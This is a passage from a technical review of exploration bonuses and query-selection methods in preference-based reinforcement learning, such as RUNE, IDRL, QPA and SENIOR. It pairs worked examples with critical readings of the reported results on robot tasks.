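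Tuning may have helped RUNE too, since Liang and colleagues tried several decay rates and reported the best results. Suppose RUNE had no effect and one run in five failed completely. There would then be a 33% chance that all five runs in a set succeeded, but a 70% chance that this happened in at least one of three sets. The consistent direction of the results across seven tasks is still some evidence that RUNE helps, but these experiments can't establish how much. Other groups have since rerun RUNE to compare it with newer techniques.

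Liang and colleagues also tested Window Close with 10 queries per feedback session instead of 50, an 80% reduction. PEBBLE's final success rate dropped considerably, while RUNE's remained high. The cut in feedback was much larger than in the table, but they tested it on only one task.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether exploration improved the reward model, using the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that cannot affect which policy is best, such as doubling every reward. On Door Open, the reward learned with RUNE came closer to the true reward than *PEBBLE*'s did, and did so sooner. This supports the idea that better exploration leads to more informative answers. But they measured the distance on states that a random policy reached, and a random policy seldom opens a door, so the result may be weak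 evidence of how accurate the reward is near the goal.

### Do three networks measure uncertainty?

RUNE assumes that its three reward models disagree most where the labeller's answers provide the least information, although the models all learn from the same answers and differ only because of randomness in their training.

Three predictions give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the models were independent draws from a normal distribution, the sample standard deviation of three would be less than half the true value 22% of the time, compared with 9% of the time for five. This may not matter much in practice. Liang and colleagues found similar learning speeds with ensembles of three, five and seven models on Door Open, perhaps because the agent averages over many steps or because the exact size of the bonus is unimportant.

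A less obvious problem is that each model can settle at a different overall level of reward, since comparisons cannot reveal such a shift. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for the reward models of language models, warns that these shifts can inflate the standard deviation. They can also hide real disagreement, as in this example:

| Behaviour | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Standard deviation |
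|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.163 |
| Reaching | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.163 |
| Pulling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three models predict that reaching is better than waving by 0.2 per step, so they agree about every comparison between the two. They disagree about pulling, which is better than waving by 0.4 according to Model 1 and no better according to Model 3. Yet RUNE would give a bonus for waving and reaching and none for pulling. If the program first subtracts each model's average over waving and reaching, the standard deviation becomes zero for those two and 0.163 for pulling, which is the only one they disagree about. *RewardUQ* does something similar with a training penalty that keeps predicted rewards centred on zero. A second penalty keeps each model's weights close to their random starting values, so that the models stay different.

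Query selection avoids this problem because it uses the predicted outcome of a comparison, in which the constants cancel. RUNE's bonus uses the reward of a single step, so the constants remain. Limiting the predictions to between −1 and 1 restricts how much the models can differ but does not remove the constants.

### Does disagreement predict errors?

Even without these shifts, disagreement is useful only if the reward models are more likely to be wrong where they disagree. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using models that judge summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one model on the full set of human answers and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set of answers sampled from those probabilities, so they could calculate the error of each prediction. The rank correlation between an ensemble's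 variance and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. In a separate test with human answers, choosing 4,096 comparisons by variance worked no better than choosing them at random.

Gleave and Irving suspect that their models were too similar because all started from the same pre-trained language model. RUNE's networks start from different random weights, so this explanation may not apply to them. Gleave and Irving also found no significant improvement from training each model on a different resample of the answers, which suggests that training all three of RUNE's networks on the same answers may do little harm.

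*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) is more positive. It reports that ten reward models built on the same language model still gave different rewards to identical responses, and interprets this as meaningful differences in the preferences they had learned. But even if the differences are meaningful, the models may not disagree most where their errors are largest.

An exploration bonus needs a less accurate estimate of uncertainty than a safety margin would. If the spread is half as large as it should be everywhere, doubling β corrects it, so ranking the states correctly matters more than getting the exact numbers right. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) found that disagreement can rank states correctly even when its size is badly wrong. Singh tested five networks that predict a four-legged robot's movements. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between their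 spread and their error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-sized estimate. This was partly because the five networks shared most of their layers, which RUNE's networks do not.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how closely disagreement among five models that predict future observations tracked error. The rank correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. This is worrying for exploration because an exploration bonus is supposed to lead the agent into unfamiliar situations, where disagreement may be least reliable as a signal.

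Neither Singh's networks nor these models predict rewards, so the figures may not apply to RUNE. Researchers could test this directly in Meta-World, where the simulator supplies the true reward, by comparing that reward with the three predictions at every step.

### Replacing the ensemble with a Kalman filter

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimate uncertainty without training several networks. Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a probability distribution over the weights of one reward model and updates it after every answer from the labeller. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. The weights are the quantity being tracked, and each answer is a measurement.

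A Kalman filter has to store a table of how the uncertainty in each weight relates to the uncertainty in every other weight. For a robot described by 17 numbers, Zhou and Biyik's reward model has 5,377 weights, so the table would need about 29 million entries. They therefore restrict the filter to 200 directions in which the weights can vary, which shrinks the table to 40,000 entries.

1. The program trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and records how its weights change.
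2. It extracts the 200 main directions of change from these records.
3. The filter starts with a broad normal distribution over positions along these directions.
4. The program draws 100 reward models from the distribution and uses them to choose a query.
5. The labeller answers, and the filter updates the distribution. It uses only the newest answer, so the network does not have to retrain on the old ones.

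An example with one direction shows what an update does. Suppose the position along that direction has mean 0 and variance 0.07, and the filter assumes a noise variance of 0.07 in the answers. These are the values Zhou and Biyik use. Suppose also that moving one unit along the direction changes the difference between the two segments' rewards by 2.

| Predicted probability of the answer received | New mean | New variance |
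|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.056 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.069 |

Answering the open question shifts the mean and reduces the variance by a fifth, while answering the predictable question barely changes either.

Zhou and Biyik choose queries by expected information gain, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the earlier example, where three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the gain is 1 − 0.646, or 0.354 bits. Like the disagreement score, it is zero for a pair when every model predicts 0.5.

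Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks with 60 queries each, using recorded behaviour and simulated answers, some of them wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted the answers to new comparisons better than an ensemble of five networks and ran about five times as fast. It also predicted better in a smaller test in which both methods used five models, so drawing 100 models was not the only source of its advantage. In that test, PreferenceEKF gave the correct answer a typical probability of about 80%, compared with 60% for the ensemble. An ensemble of 100 networks reached 73%.

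The choice of queries contributed little to PreferenceEKF's better predictions, however. Choosing queries by information gain rather than at random raised the ensemble's average score over the 60 queries by 0.12, but raised PreferenceEKF's by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant. Even with random queries, PreferenceEKF scored higher on average than the ensemble did with chosen ones. It seems to learn more from each answer, which saves feedback, but that is not evidence that its uncertainty would guide an agent to better behaviour.

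Better reward predictions also did not produce better agents. Policies trained on each method's rewards performed about equally well, and either matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. When the answers came from many different people, no method predicted preferences well, and none did better by choosing queries than by picking them at random. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in taste between the labellers, which a single normal distribution cannot represent.

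The agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, so these experiments involved no exploration. PreferenceEKF could supply a bonus like RUNE's, for example the standard deviation of its 100 predicted rewards at each step. Zhou and Biyik leave the use of PreferenceEKF for exploration to future work.

### A stronger bonus for acrobatic flight

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* keeps the ensemble but changes how it is trained and gives disagreement far more weight. The task is a powerloop, in which a small drone flies repeated vertical loops. Its method, REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence), uses five reward models and makes three changes to Preference PPO.

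The first change brings the disagreement into the training of the reward models. REC treats the reward at each step as a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. Adding the steps together gives each segment A a mean μ(A) and a standard deviation σ(A), and the probability that the labeller prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 0.92. If both are 2, it falls to 0.64. To stop the models from converging on identical predictions, an extra training term pushes their average standard deviation towards 0.05.

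REC then adds a random bonus at each step, equal to the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and the ensemble's standard deviation. The bonus averages 0.8 times the standard deviation. This factor is 16 times RUNE's starting weight and does not decay. For predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, REC's average bonus is 0.195, while RUNE's is initially 0.012.

Before each round of reward training, the program tests every model on the newest answers and restarts the worst one with random weights.

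The target of 0.05 makes the standard deviation harder to interpret as uncertainty. More answers should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but the target holds the average standard deviation on the labelled behaviour at a level the programmer chose. The overall size of the bonus therefore no longer shows how much the ensemble has learned, although differences between states can still be informative.

The researchers added the changes one at a time and trained three agents with each version, using 1,000 scripted answers. The table gives the best average reward during training, with its standard deviation:

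| Version | Drone powerloop | Simulated walker |
|---|---|---|
| Preference PPO | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
| + new preference formula | 281.0 ± 187.4 | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
| + disagreement bonus | 153.9 ± 174.2 | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
| + restarting the worst model (REC) | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |
| PPO with the hand-written reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |

On the walker, the bonus raised the average reward. On the drone, it lowered the reward from 281.0 to 153.9, and only the version that also restarted the worst model did well. The researchers name the bonus as one of the two largest sources of improvement on both tasks, but their drone results do not support this. The bonus may help only when the models remain different enough for their disagreement to be informative. But the researchers did not test restarting without the bonus, so the entire gain on the drone might come from better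 reward models. Chance could also explain much of the pattern, since each version had only three runs and the results varied widely.

They also trained an agent with 1,000 answers from the person who had written the reward formula. Leaving out ties, that person's choices matched the formula only 60.7% of the time. Labelling and training took 4 hours and 43 minutes in total, and the resulting policy flew powerloops on a real 220-gram drone. The policy from ordinary Preference PPO also flew them, so the real flights do not show that the bonus was necessary. Using human answers alone, REC also learned a vertical figure-of-eight that nobody had written a reward for.

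A heavy weight on disagreement can also send the agent to places where the answers would be of little use. Suppose the models' predictions for an action are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.424, so REC's average bonus brings the total to 0.54. That is higher than the total for an action that every model rates at 0.52, even though no model rates the uncertain action above 0.5. Learning which prediction is right would not change which action is better.

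## Exploring only where it can change the policy

Reward models can also disagree about something that every sensible policy has to do. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on one of two shelves. The reward for lifting the cup may be very uncertain, but the arm has to lift it to reach either shelf. A query about lifting takes as much of the labeller's time as one about the shelves, but doesn't help the arm choose between them.

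One way to avoid this waste is to work out which policies might be best and ask only about the differences between them. Another, which takes less computation, is to concentrate queries or exploration on behaviour close to what the agent already does.

### Asking what separates the best candidates

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the principle with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The robot has time for four moves, which leaves two routes worth considering. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. The paper's method, IDRL, therefore asks about only those two foods, while a method that tries to learn every reward equally well asks about all four.

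IDRL works as follows.

1. The program keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the answers so far.
2. It draws several reward functions from this distribution and trains a policy for each. These policies are the candidates, since each would be close to optimal if its reward function were the true one.
3. It finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
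4. It picks the query whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
5. The labeller answers, and the program updates the distribution.

Lindner and colleagues considered choosing queries that reveal which policy is optimal. That would require computing a probability for every possible policy, which is intractable. It would also use queries to distinguish between policies that earn almost the same return, where choosing the wrong one would matter little.

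A policy's expected return is the number of times it visits each state, multiplied by that state's reward and added up. When the program subtracts one return from another, any state that both policies visit equally often drops out. Suppose two candidates both spend eight steps in a corridor. One then spends two steps in the left room and the other spends two steps in the right room. With c, l and r for the reward per step in the corridor and the two rooms,

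return of the left policy = 8c + 2l

return of the right policy = 8c + 2r

difference = 2l − 2r

Suppose the three rewards are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for c and 0.2 for each of l and r, and the labeller can state the exact reward of one place.

| Question | Variance of the left policy's return | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 16.16 | 0.32 |
| Corridor | 0.16 | 0.32 |
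| Left room | 16.00 | 0.16 |

Asking about the corridor removes 99% of the uncertainty about how much the left policy earns, but none of the uncertainty about which room is better. IDRL would therefore select a question about a room. If the predictions of RUNE's reward models had the same spreads, RUNE's bonus would be two and a half times as large in the corridor as in either room.

The corridor's reward cancels only because both candidates spend the same time there. A third candidate that stays in the corridor for all ten steps would have a return of 10c. The difference between its return and the left policy's is 2c − 2l, with a variance of 1.16, so IDRL would pick that pair and ask about the corridor first. The choice of query therefore depends on the candidates, and IDRL may miss the most important question if no candidate resembles the best policy.

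### Savings and costs of IDRL

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated answers. In one experiment, a simulated swimmer and a four-legged "ant" had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated short clips. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings. Regret is how far the learned policy's return fell short of the optimum.

| Query selection | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
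| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first queried clips near the starting position, then clips further along the corridor as the learned policy began to move. The other rules spread their queries over the whole corridor. IDRL's reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall, but it led to much better policies. Each IDRL run took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three for the simpler rules.

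The advantage was less consistent when the expert compared clips. Lindner and colleagues built a neural-network version of IDRL and ran it on eight simulated movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each. On average, it learned good policies faster than the alternatives. It did clearly better on a one-legged hopper, about equally well on a two-legged walker, and worse than random selection on a running "half-cheetah".

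Part of the average gain came from exploration. The neural-network version trains three candidate policies alongside the main one, and these also act in the environment and supply segments for queries. Removing their segments from the pool worsened results on most tasks but improved them on the swimmer. Training the extra policies made IDRL take about four times as long. Lindner and colleagues also assume that steps in the environment are easy to collect, which is often untrue for a physical robot.

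*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a fixed set of recordings. It trains several reward models and, for each, a value function that estimates the total reward to expect. It then chooses the pair for which two value functions disagree most about the difference in value between the recordings. Suppose one function assigns recordings A and B values of 10 and 6, and another assigns them 7 and 3. Both put A ahead by 4, so the pair scores |(10 − 7) − (6 − 3)| = 0, although the functions disagree about each recording's value. If the second function assigned 5 and 9 instead, the score would be |(10 − 5) − (6 − 9)| = 8.

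With 10 queries per task, OPRIDE averaged a normalised return of 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks, compared with 57.0 for IDRL and 30.4 for a method based on disagreement between reward models. A more controlled test on seven tasks changed only the rule for choosing queries. Random selection averaged 58, disagreement 57 and OPRIDE's rule 83. About two-thirds of OPRIDE's gain over random selection came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping.

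This is good evidence for choosing queries by their effect on value, although the recordings also contribute to the scores. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent on the same recordings with a reward of zero everywhere, it still scored 57.5 on the Push task, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE. Because the recordings are fixed, the experiments also cannot test whether the rule would lead an agent to better behaviour.

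### Queries about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Most of the behaviour in a replay buffer comes from policies that the agent has since replaced. After 500 episodes, the latest ten make up 2% of the buffer, so if the program draws two segments at random, the chance that both come from those ten is 1 in 2,500. The labeller's answers may improve the reward model in general, but they concern behaviour that the agent no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why elaborate selection rules often do little better than random choice.

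Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. They first show it in a navigation task with eight queries, where the agent has to cross a square to the opposite corner. Random and disagreement selection typically picked segments outside the area the current policy visited. An agent whose queries came from recent runs learned much better. On three walking and running tasks, they also calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments. The likelihood was low for *PEBBLE*'s queries. Taking queries from recent runs raised both the likelihood and the agent's performance.

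Their remedy, QPA (Query-Policy Alignment), takes about 20 lines of code on top of *PEBBLE*:

- The labeller compares random pairs of segments from the most recent runs. Hu and colleagues kept the last 10 runs on most tasks and 30 or 60 on robot-arm tasks.
- Half of each training batch comes from those recent runs and half from the whole buffer. This lasts until the feedback budget runs out.
- The program cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each labelled pair and gives them all the same answer, which provides more training examples at no cost to the labeller.

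QPA needs only one reward model, since it does not measure disagreement. Hu and colleagues justify it with an error bound. Let ε be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let α be the average error of the Q-network in fitting that learned reward there. The average error in the estimated value of those actions is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

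where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the limit is 1.1. Errors elsewhere do not enter the bound, which supports spending the labeller's time on current behaviour. But the bound covers only the evaluation of the current policy. It gives no assurance that the agent can recognise a better action that this policy never takes.

### How much feedback QPA saves

Hu and colleagues tested several query budgets with a scripted teacher. The table shows average returns over five runs.

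| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Cheetah-run | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
| Quadruped-run | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |

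On Walker-walk, QPA with 60 queries did better than *PEBBLE* with 150. On the other two tasks, QPA roughly matched *PEBBLE* with 40% fewer queries. Returns varied by about 60 to 200 points between runs, so these reductions are approximate, but QPA scored higher at every number of queries tested. The evidence from arm tasks is much weaker. On Door Unlock with 2,000 queries, QPA succeeded 80% of the time and *PEBBLE* 74%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for each.

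Hu and colleagues also had two people answer 100 queries about the running cheetah, and QPA again learned better than PEBBLE. The cheetah trained on human answers moved more naturally than one trained on scripted answers, which sometimes rolled over. The scripted teacher scored only forward speed, so it ranked a cheetah sliding along on its back above one standing still.

QPA is mainly a way of selecting queries. It adds no exploration bonus and relies on the randomness in how soft actor-critic chooses actions. Removing the part of the algorithm that encourages this randomness made the agents perform worse. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, in the hope of finding better behaviour there, also lowered performance on walking and running tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that trying varied actions can help the agent even where asking about a wider range of old behaviour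 wastes feedback.

### Exploring just beyond the current policy

Training changes the policy, so the next version will behave slightly differently from anything the labeller has compared. *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Proximal Policy Exploration (PPE) to address this problem. A later version, *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that reward models judge behaviour reliably only when it resembles the labelled examples. Reward errors on behaviour close to the current policy's do the most immediate damage because they misdirect the next update.

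PPE has two parts. The first sends the agent towards behaviour that is close to its current policy but rare in the data. If a robot arm currently pulls a drawer straight out, for example, this part would favour pulls at a slightly different angle or speed, whereas a novelty bonus might send the gripper to the far side of the table. The second part mixes familiar and unfamiliar behaviour in the queries, so that the reward model learns about new behaviour without losing accuracy on the old.

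Zhu and colleagues report that, on continuous-control tasks, PPE used feedback and environment steps more efficiently than the methods they compared it with. In the 2024 experiments, encouraging variety in the feedback substantially improved feedback efficiency. This seems to conflict with the finding that QPA did worse when some queries came from the whole buffer. A possible explanation is that variety helps when it shows behavior the policy could move toward next, and the whole buffer mostly contains behavior the policy has already produced.

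### When the current policy is far from a good one

Staying close to the current policy works if small improvements lead to a good policy. Suppose a robot arm should open a drawer but has learned to press on the drawer's front, because the labeller preferred touching the drawer to waving above it. Small variations change the angle of the press but don't open the drawer, so the labeller's answers only make the arm better at pressing. If the arm hooked the handle once early in practice, that segment is still in the replay buffer, but QPA will never show it to the labeller because it isn't from the last 30 runs.

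The test in which old segments wasted feedback does not rule out this problem, because it used walking and running tasks, where small improvements usually lead towards a good gait. Progress in opening a drawer is less gradual, since the gripper has to catch the handle before pulling can work.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows QPA getting stuck in this way. In the paper's navigation task, QPA and PB² started from the same four answers and learned similar rewards that favoured the upper left of the map. After 20 answers, QPA was still there, while PB² had found a path to the region with the highest reward.

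PB² trains three agents. One maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that let a classifier identify which agent was there, which encourages the agents to visit different states. They receive this bonus only while their predicted return is at least 90% of the first agent's. This keeps them from useless behaviour, but it also limits how far they can depart from the behaviour a wrong reward model favours. For example, if the model gives pulling a low reward, an agent that pulls loses its bonus.

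The average results are more mixed than the example. In a maze, PB² scored lower than QPA after 8 queries (19 to 31) but higher after 20 (146 to 111). In the navigation task, PB² was far ahead after 4 queries and slightly behind after 10. Each average covers five runs, which varied widely.

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, that queries about current behaviour can give guidance that is too local. The reward model then overfits to early answers, and the agent overestimates the value of its actions. Their method selectively resets the reward model and the Q-network when this seems to be happening. A reset can undo a wrong early conclusion, but the agent still needs a way to try the behaviour it has missed.

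IDRL could in principle escape more easily, because its candidate policies need not resemble the current one. If the answers so far don't rule out that pulling is best, some of the reward functions it samples should favour pulling, and training on one of them might produce a policy that pulls. This requires a realistic spread of reward functions, which a small ensemble may not provide. When Driss and colleagues gave each agent its own reward model from an ordinary ensemble, without a bonus for being different, the models soon became very similar and the agents did about as well as QPA on walking tasks.

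### A bonus based on earlier queries

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, use the labelled comparisons themselves to decide where the agent should explore. Their method gives a bonus for gripper positions that are common in the labelled data but that the agent has seldom visited. For a gripper position p,

g(p) = preference density at p / visit density at p

The program estimates both densities by placing a small bell curve on each recorded position and summing the curves. It fits the preference density to positions from the labelled comparisons and the visit density to a sample from the replay buffer. It then rescales g to between 0 and 1 and adds it to the learned reward with a weight that starts at 0.1 and decays exponentially.

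An example with invented densities shows the effect:

| Gripper position | Preference density | Visit density | g | Bonus before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the drawer handle | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Beside the drawer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Above the table | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Far corner | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 |

SENIOR's bonus is largest at the handle, whereas a pure novelty bonus would be largest in the far corner, which the agent has visited least. If further visits raise the visit density at the handle to 1.6, g falls to 0.5 there, and the position beside the drawer becomes more attractive. However, the rescaling makes the bonus sensitive to outliers. If the visit density in the far corner were only 0.0005, g would be 20 there, and the bonus at the handle would drop from 1.00 to 0.19.

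Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates and reported the best results. If the bonus's weight decays at every training step, as in RUNE, even the slowest rate reduces it from 0.1 to 0.0007 over the first 50,000 steps of a million-step run. The bonus would then act mainly at the start of training, and any later benefit would come from what the agent had already found.

### Preferred places or merely compared places

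Ni and colleagues say the bonus encourages visits to unfamiliar states that people prefer. But their algorithm fits the preference density to the preference dataset, which stores both segments of each pair along with the labeller's answer. They do not mention removing the rejected segments, so the method as described lets a rejected segment raise the density as much as a chosen one.

Suppose the labeller answers 20 queries, each comparing a segment at the handle with one in the air above the table, and chooses the handle every time. The two places would still have equal preference densities, so the bonus would favour the handle only if the agent had visited it less often. The bonus therefore directs the agent to places that the queries have covered, and the preference for the handle has to come from the learned reward.

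Such a bonus could still be useful, because the queries tend to show segments with a lot of movement, and if those are often close to the object, the bonus will lead the gripper there too. Using only the preferred segments would be closer to the stated aim, and a simple experiment could compare the two versions. The bonus also depends only on the gripper's position, so it is the same whether the gripper is grasping the handle or hovering at the same spot with open fingers.

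*Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) presents LOPE, a method that uses human preferences directly, without training a reward model. LOPE first improves the policy using rewards from the environment, then moves it towards those preferences in a separate step. Unlike SENIOR, it needs a task that already provides some reward.

### Pairs with clear and distinct motion

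SENIOR also changes which pairs the labeller compares. A segment in which the arm barely moves shows the labeller little about the task, even when its reward is very uncertain. Two segments with almost the same movement are hard to tell apart. SENIOR therefore scores random pairs from the replay buffer in two stages.

The first stage measures movement by estimating how densely the gripper's positions are packed together in each segment. The density is high at every step if the gripper stays in one place and low if it travels. The motion score of a pair is 1 divided by the sum of these densities over both segments, and the program keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. For example, suppose each segment has three steps along a line and the density is estimated using bell curves with a width of 1 cm. The score is 0.42 if the gripper stays at 0 cm in both segments, and 1.25 if it moves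 from 0 to 5 to 10 cm in both.

In the second stage, the program uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the positions in each segment vary most. It then selects the pairs of segments whose directions have the lowest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The second score relies on principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the gripper moved but not the direction. Pulling a drawer out and pushing it in follow the same line, so the score cannot reliably separate them, even though a labeller would find them easy to compare. Depending on how the software chooses the sign of the component, two identical movements could also get a similarity of −1 and be selected as a distinct pair. Ni and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

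### Success on six arm tasks

Ni and colleagues compared SENIOR with five other methods on six Meta-World tasks, using a scripted teacher and five runs per task. They allowed 250 queries on four tasks and 1,000 on Door Open and Door Unlock. They built SENIOR on two base methods, *PEBBLE* and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN). MRN also adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting Q-network predicts the teacher's answers. The table shows average success rates.

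| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| RUNE on PEBBLE | 56% | 60% |
| QPA on PEBBLE | 45% | 53% |
| SENIOR on PEBBLE | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| RUNE on MRN | 59% | 70% |
| SENIOR on MRN | 88% | 97% |

SENIOR improved both base methods by much more than RUNE did. QPA's 53% is more fairly compared with the 86% for SENIOR on PEBBLE than with the 97% for SENIOR on MRN, because QPA did not use MRN. The difference is still large. SENIOR's biggest advantage on a single task was on Door Open, where SENIOR on MRN always succeeded and no other group's method exceeded 60%.

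QPA's average combines widely varying results, from 90% on Door Lock to 26% on Window Close. On Door Unlock, QPA reached 28% and *PEBBLE* reached 52%. Hu and colleagues had found QPA slightly ahead on the same task with twice as many queries. Results on arm tasks vary so much between runs that neither ranking is reliable.

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR's exploration bonus and selection rule by removing each in turn. Either part alone did better than MRN on all six tasks, and the two together did best. The selection rule contributed most on Door Lock and the exploration bonus on Handle Press. They also mapped where the gripper went during training on Door Lock. By 200,000 steps, the agent with SENIOR's bonus was concentrating on the area around the lock, while RUNE's agent was not.

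A scripted teacher never finds a pair hard to compare, so easier questions could not have improved its answers. The selection rule's gain must therefore have come from more informative segments. People might benefit more from clear and distinct motion, but these experiments did not test that.

### The four-fold saving on Door Lock

Ni and colleagues also ran Door Lock and Window Open with budgets of 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 queries. SENIOR on MRN had the highest success rate at every budget. On Door Lock it reached nearly 100% with 250 queries, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Ni and colleagues conclude that SENIOR is at least four times as feedback-efficient.

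The four-fold saving depends on the choice of target. In the main comparison, which also used 250 queries on Door Lock, QPA reached 90% and *PEBBLE* 82%, so the saving applies to getting from roughly 80 or 90% to nearly 100%. Those last points matter for a robot that has to work reliably, but the saving would be much smaller for a target of 80%.

It is also weak evidence that exploration saves queries, because Door Lock is the task where most of the gain came from the selection rule. Testing the exploration bonus alone at all four budgets, especially on Handle Press, would show how much feedback it saves.

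### Wrong answers and a real arm

On Door Lock and Handle Press, Ni and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with wrong ones. With 250 queries, that is only 25 wrong answers, yet the success rates of both SENIOR's selection rule and QPA fell sharply. Ni and colleagues think this shows that the selection rule normally obtains high-quality feedback. A simpler reading is that choosing pairs with clear motion does not protect the reward model from wrong answers.

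A second test removed queries about segments with low true reward. This seems to have lowered the success rate of SENIOR's rule on both tasks and raised QPA's on Handle Press, although the published description mixes up the labels of the two tests. If that reading is right, comparisons between low-reward segments were helping SENIOR's rule.

Finally, Ni and colleagues tested the policies on a physical UR5 robot arm. They adapted the Meta-World simulation to match the real set-up, trained the policies in it and transferred them to the arm without further training. They used 1,000 queries for Door Open, 50 for Door Close and 250 for each of the box tasks. The table shows the success rate on the real arm over 20 attempts per task.

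| Method | Door Open | Door Close | Box Open | Box Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 50% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| RUNE on PEBBLE | 40% | 65% | 40% | 30% |
| QPA on PEBBLE | 30% | 95% | 35% | 35% |
| MRN | 55% | 80% | 35% | 30% |
| RUNE on MRN | 40% | 100% | 55% | 35% |
| SENIOR on MRN | 85% | 100% | 90% | 60% |

SENIOR did best or tied for best on every task, but on Door Open and Box Open the differences appeared only on the real arm. In simulation, every method reached at least 95% on Door Open, and SENIOR, QPA and RUNE on MRN all reached 90% on Box Open. The real-arm results on those two tasks therefore measure how well a policy works despite noisy cameras and imperfect simulation, and are weak evidence of how many queries it took to learn. Ni and colleagues tested only the best policy from each method's training runs, so some of the difference may also come from which policy happened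 to transfer well.

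## Optimistic planning with a learned model of the environment

An agent trained with any of the exploration bonuses described so far has to try a behaviour before it can learn where that behaviour leads. Nabail and colleagues gave their agent a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent can use this model to estimate where many untried action sequences would lead and compare them before acting.

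UBP2 (Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning) favors plans with a high predicted return, but it also raises a plan's score when the method's models disagree about the outcome. This makes it optimistic, because it treats uncertainty about a plan as a reason to try it. Earlier preference-based methods that planned with a dynamics model relied on human demonstrations or on a model trained in advance, but UBP2 starts without either.

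### From imagined runs to one real action

UBP2 trains separate ensembles of reward models, dynamics models and value models. The value models estimate the reward still to come after a given state. At every step in the real environment, UBP2 plans as follows.

1. The planner draws 512 sequences of actions, each 7 or 11 steps long depending on the task.
2. The dynamics model predicts the states that each sequence would pass through, which gives 512 imagined trajectories.
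3. The planner scores each trajectory by its expected return plus its uncertainty.
4. It keeps the 64 best sequences and draws new ones that resemble them. It goes through this cycle six times.
5. The robot executes only the first action of the final plan, observes the real next state and plans again.

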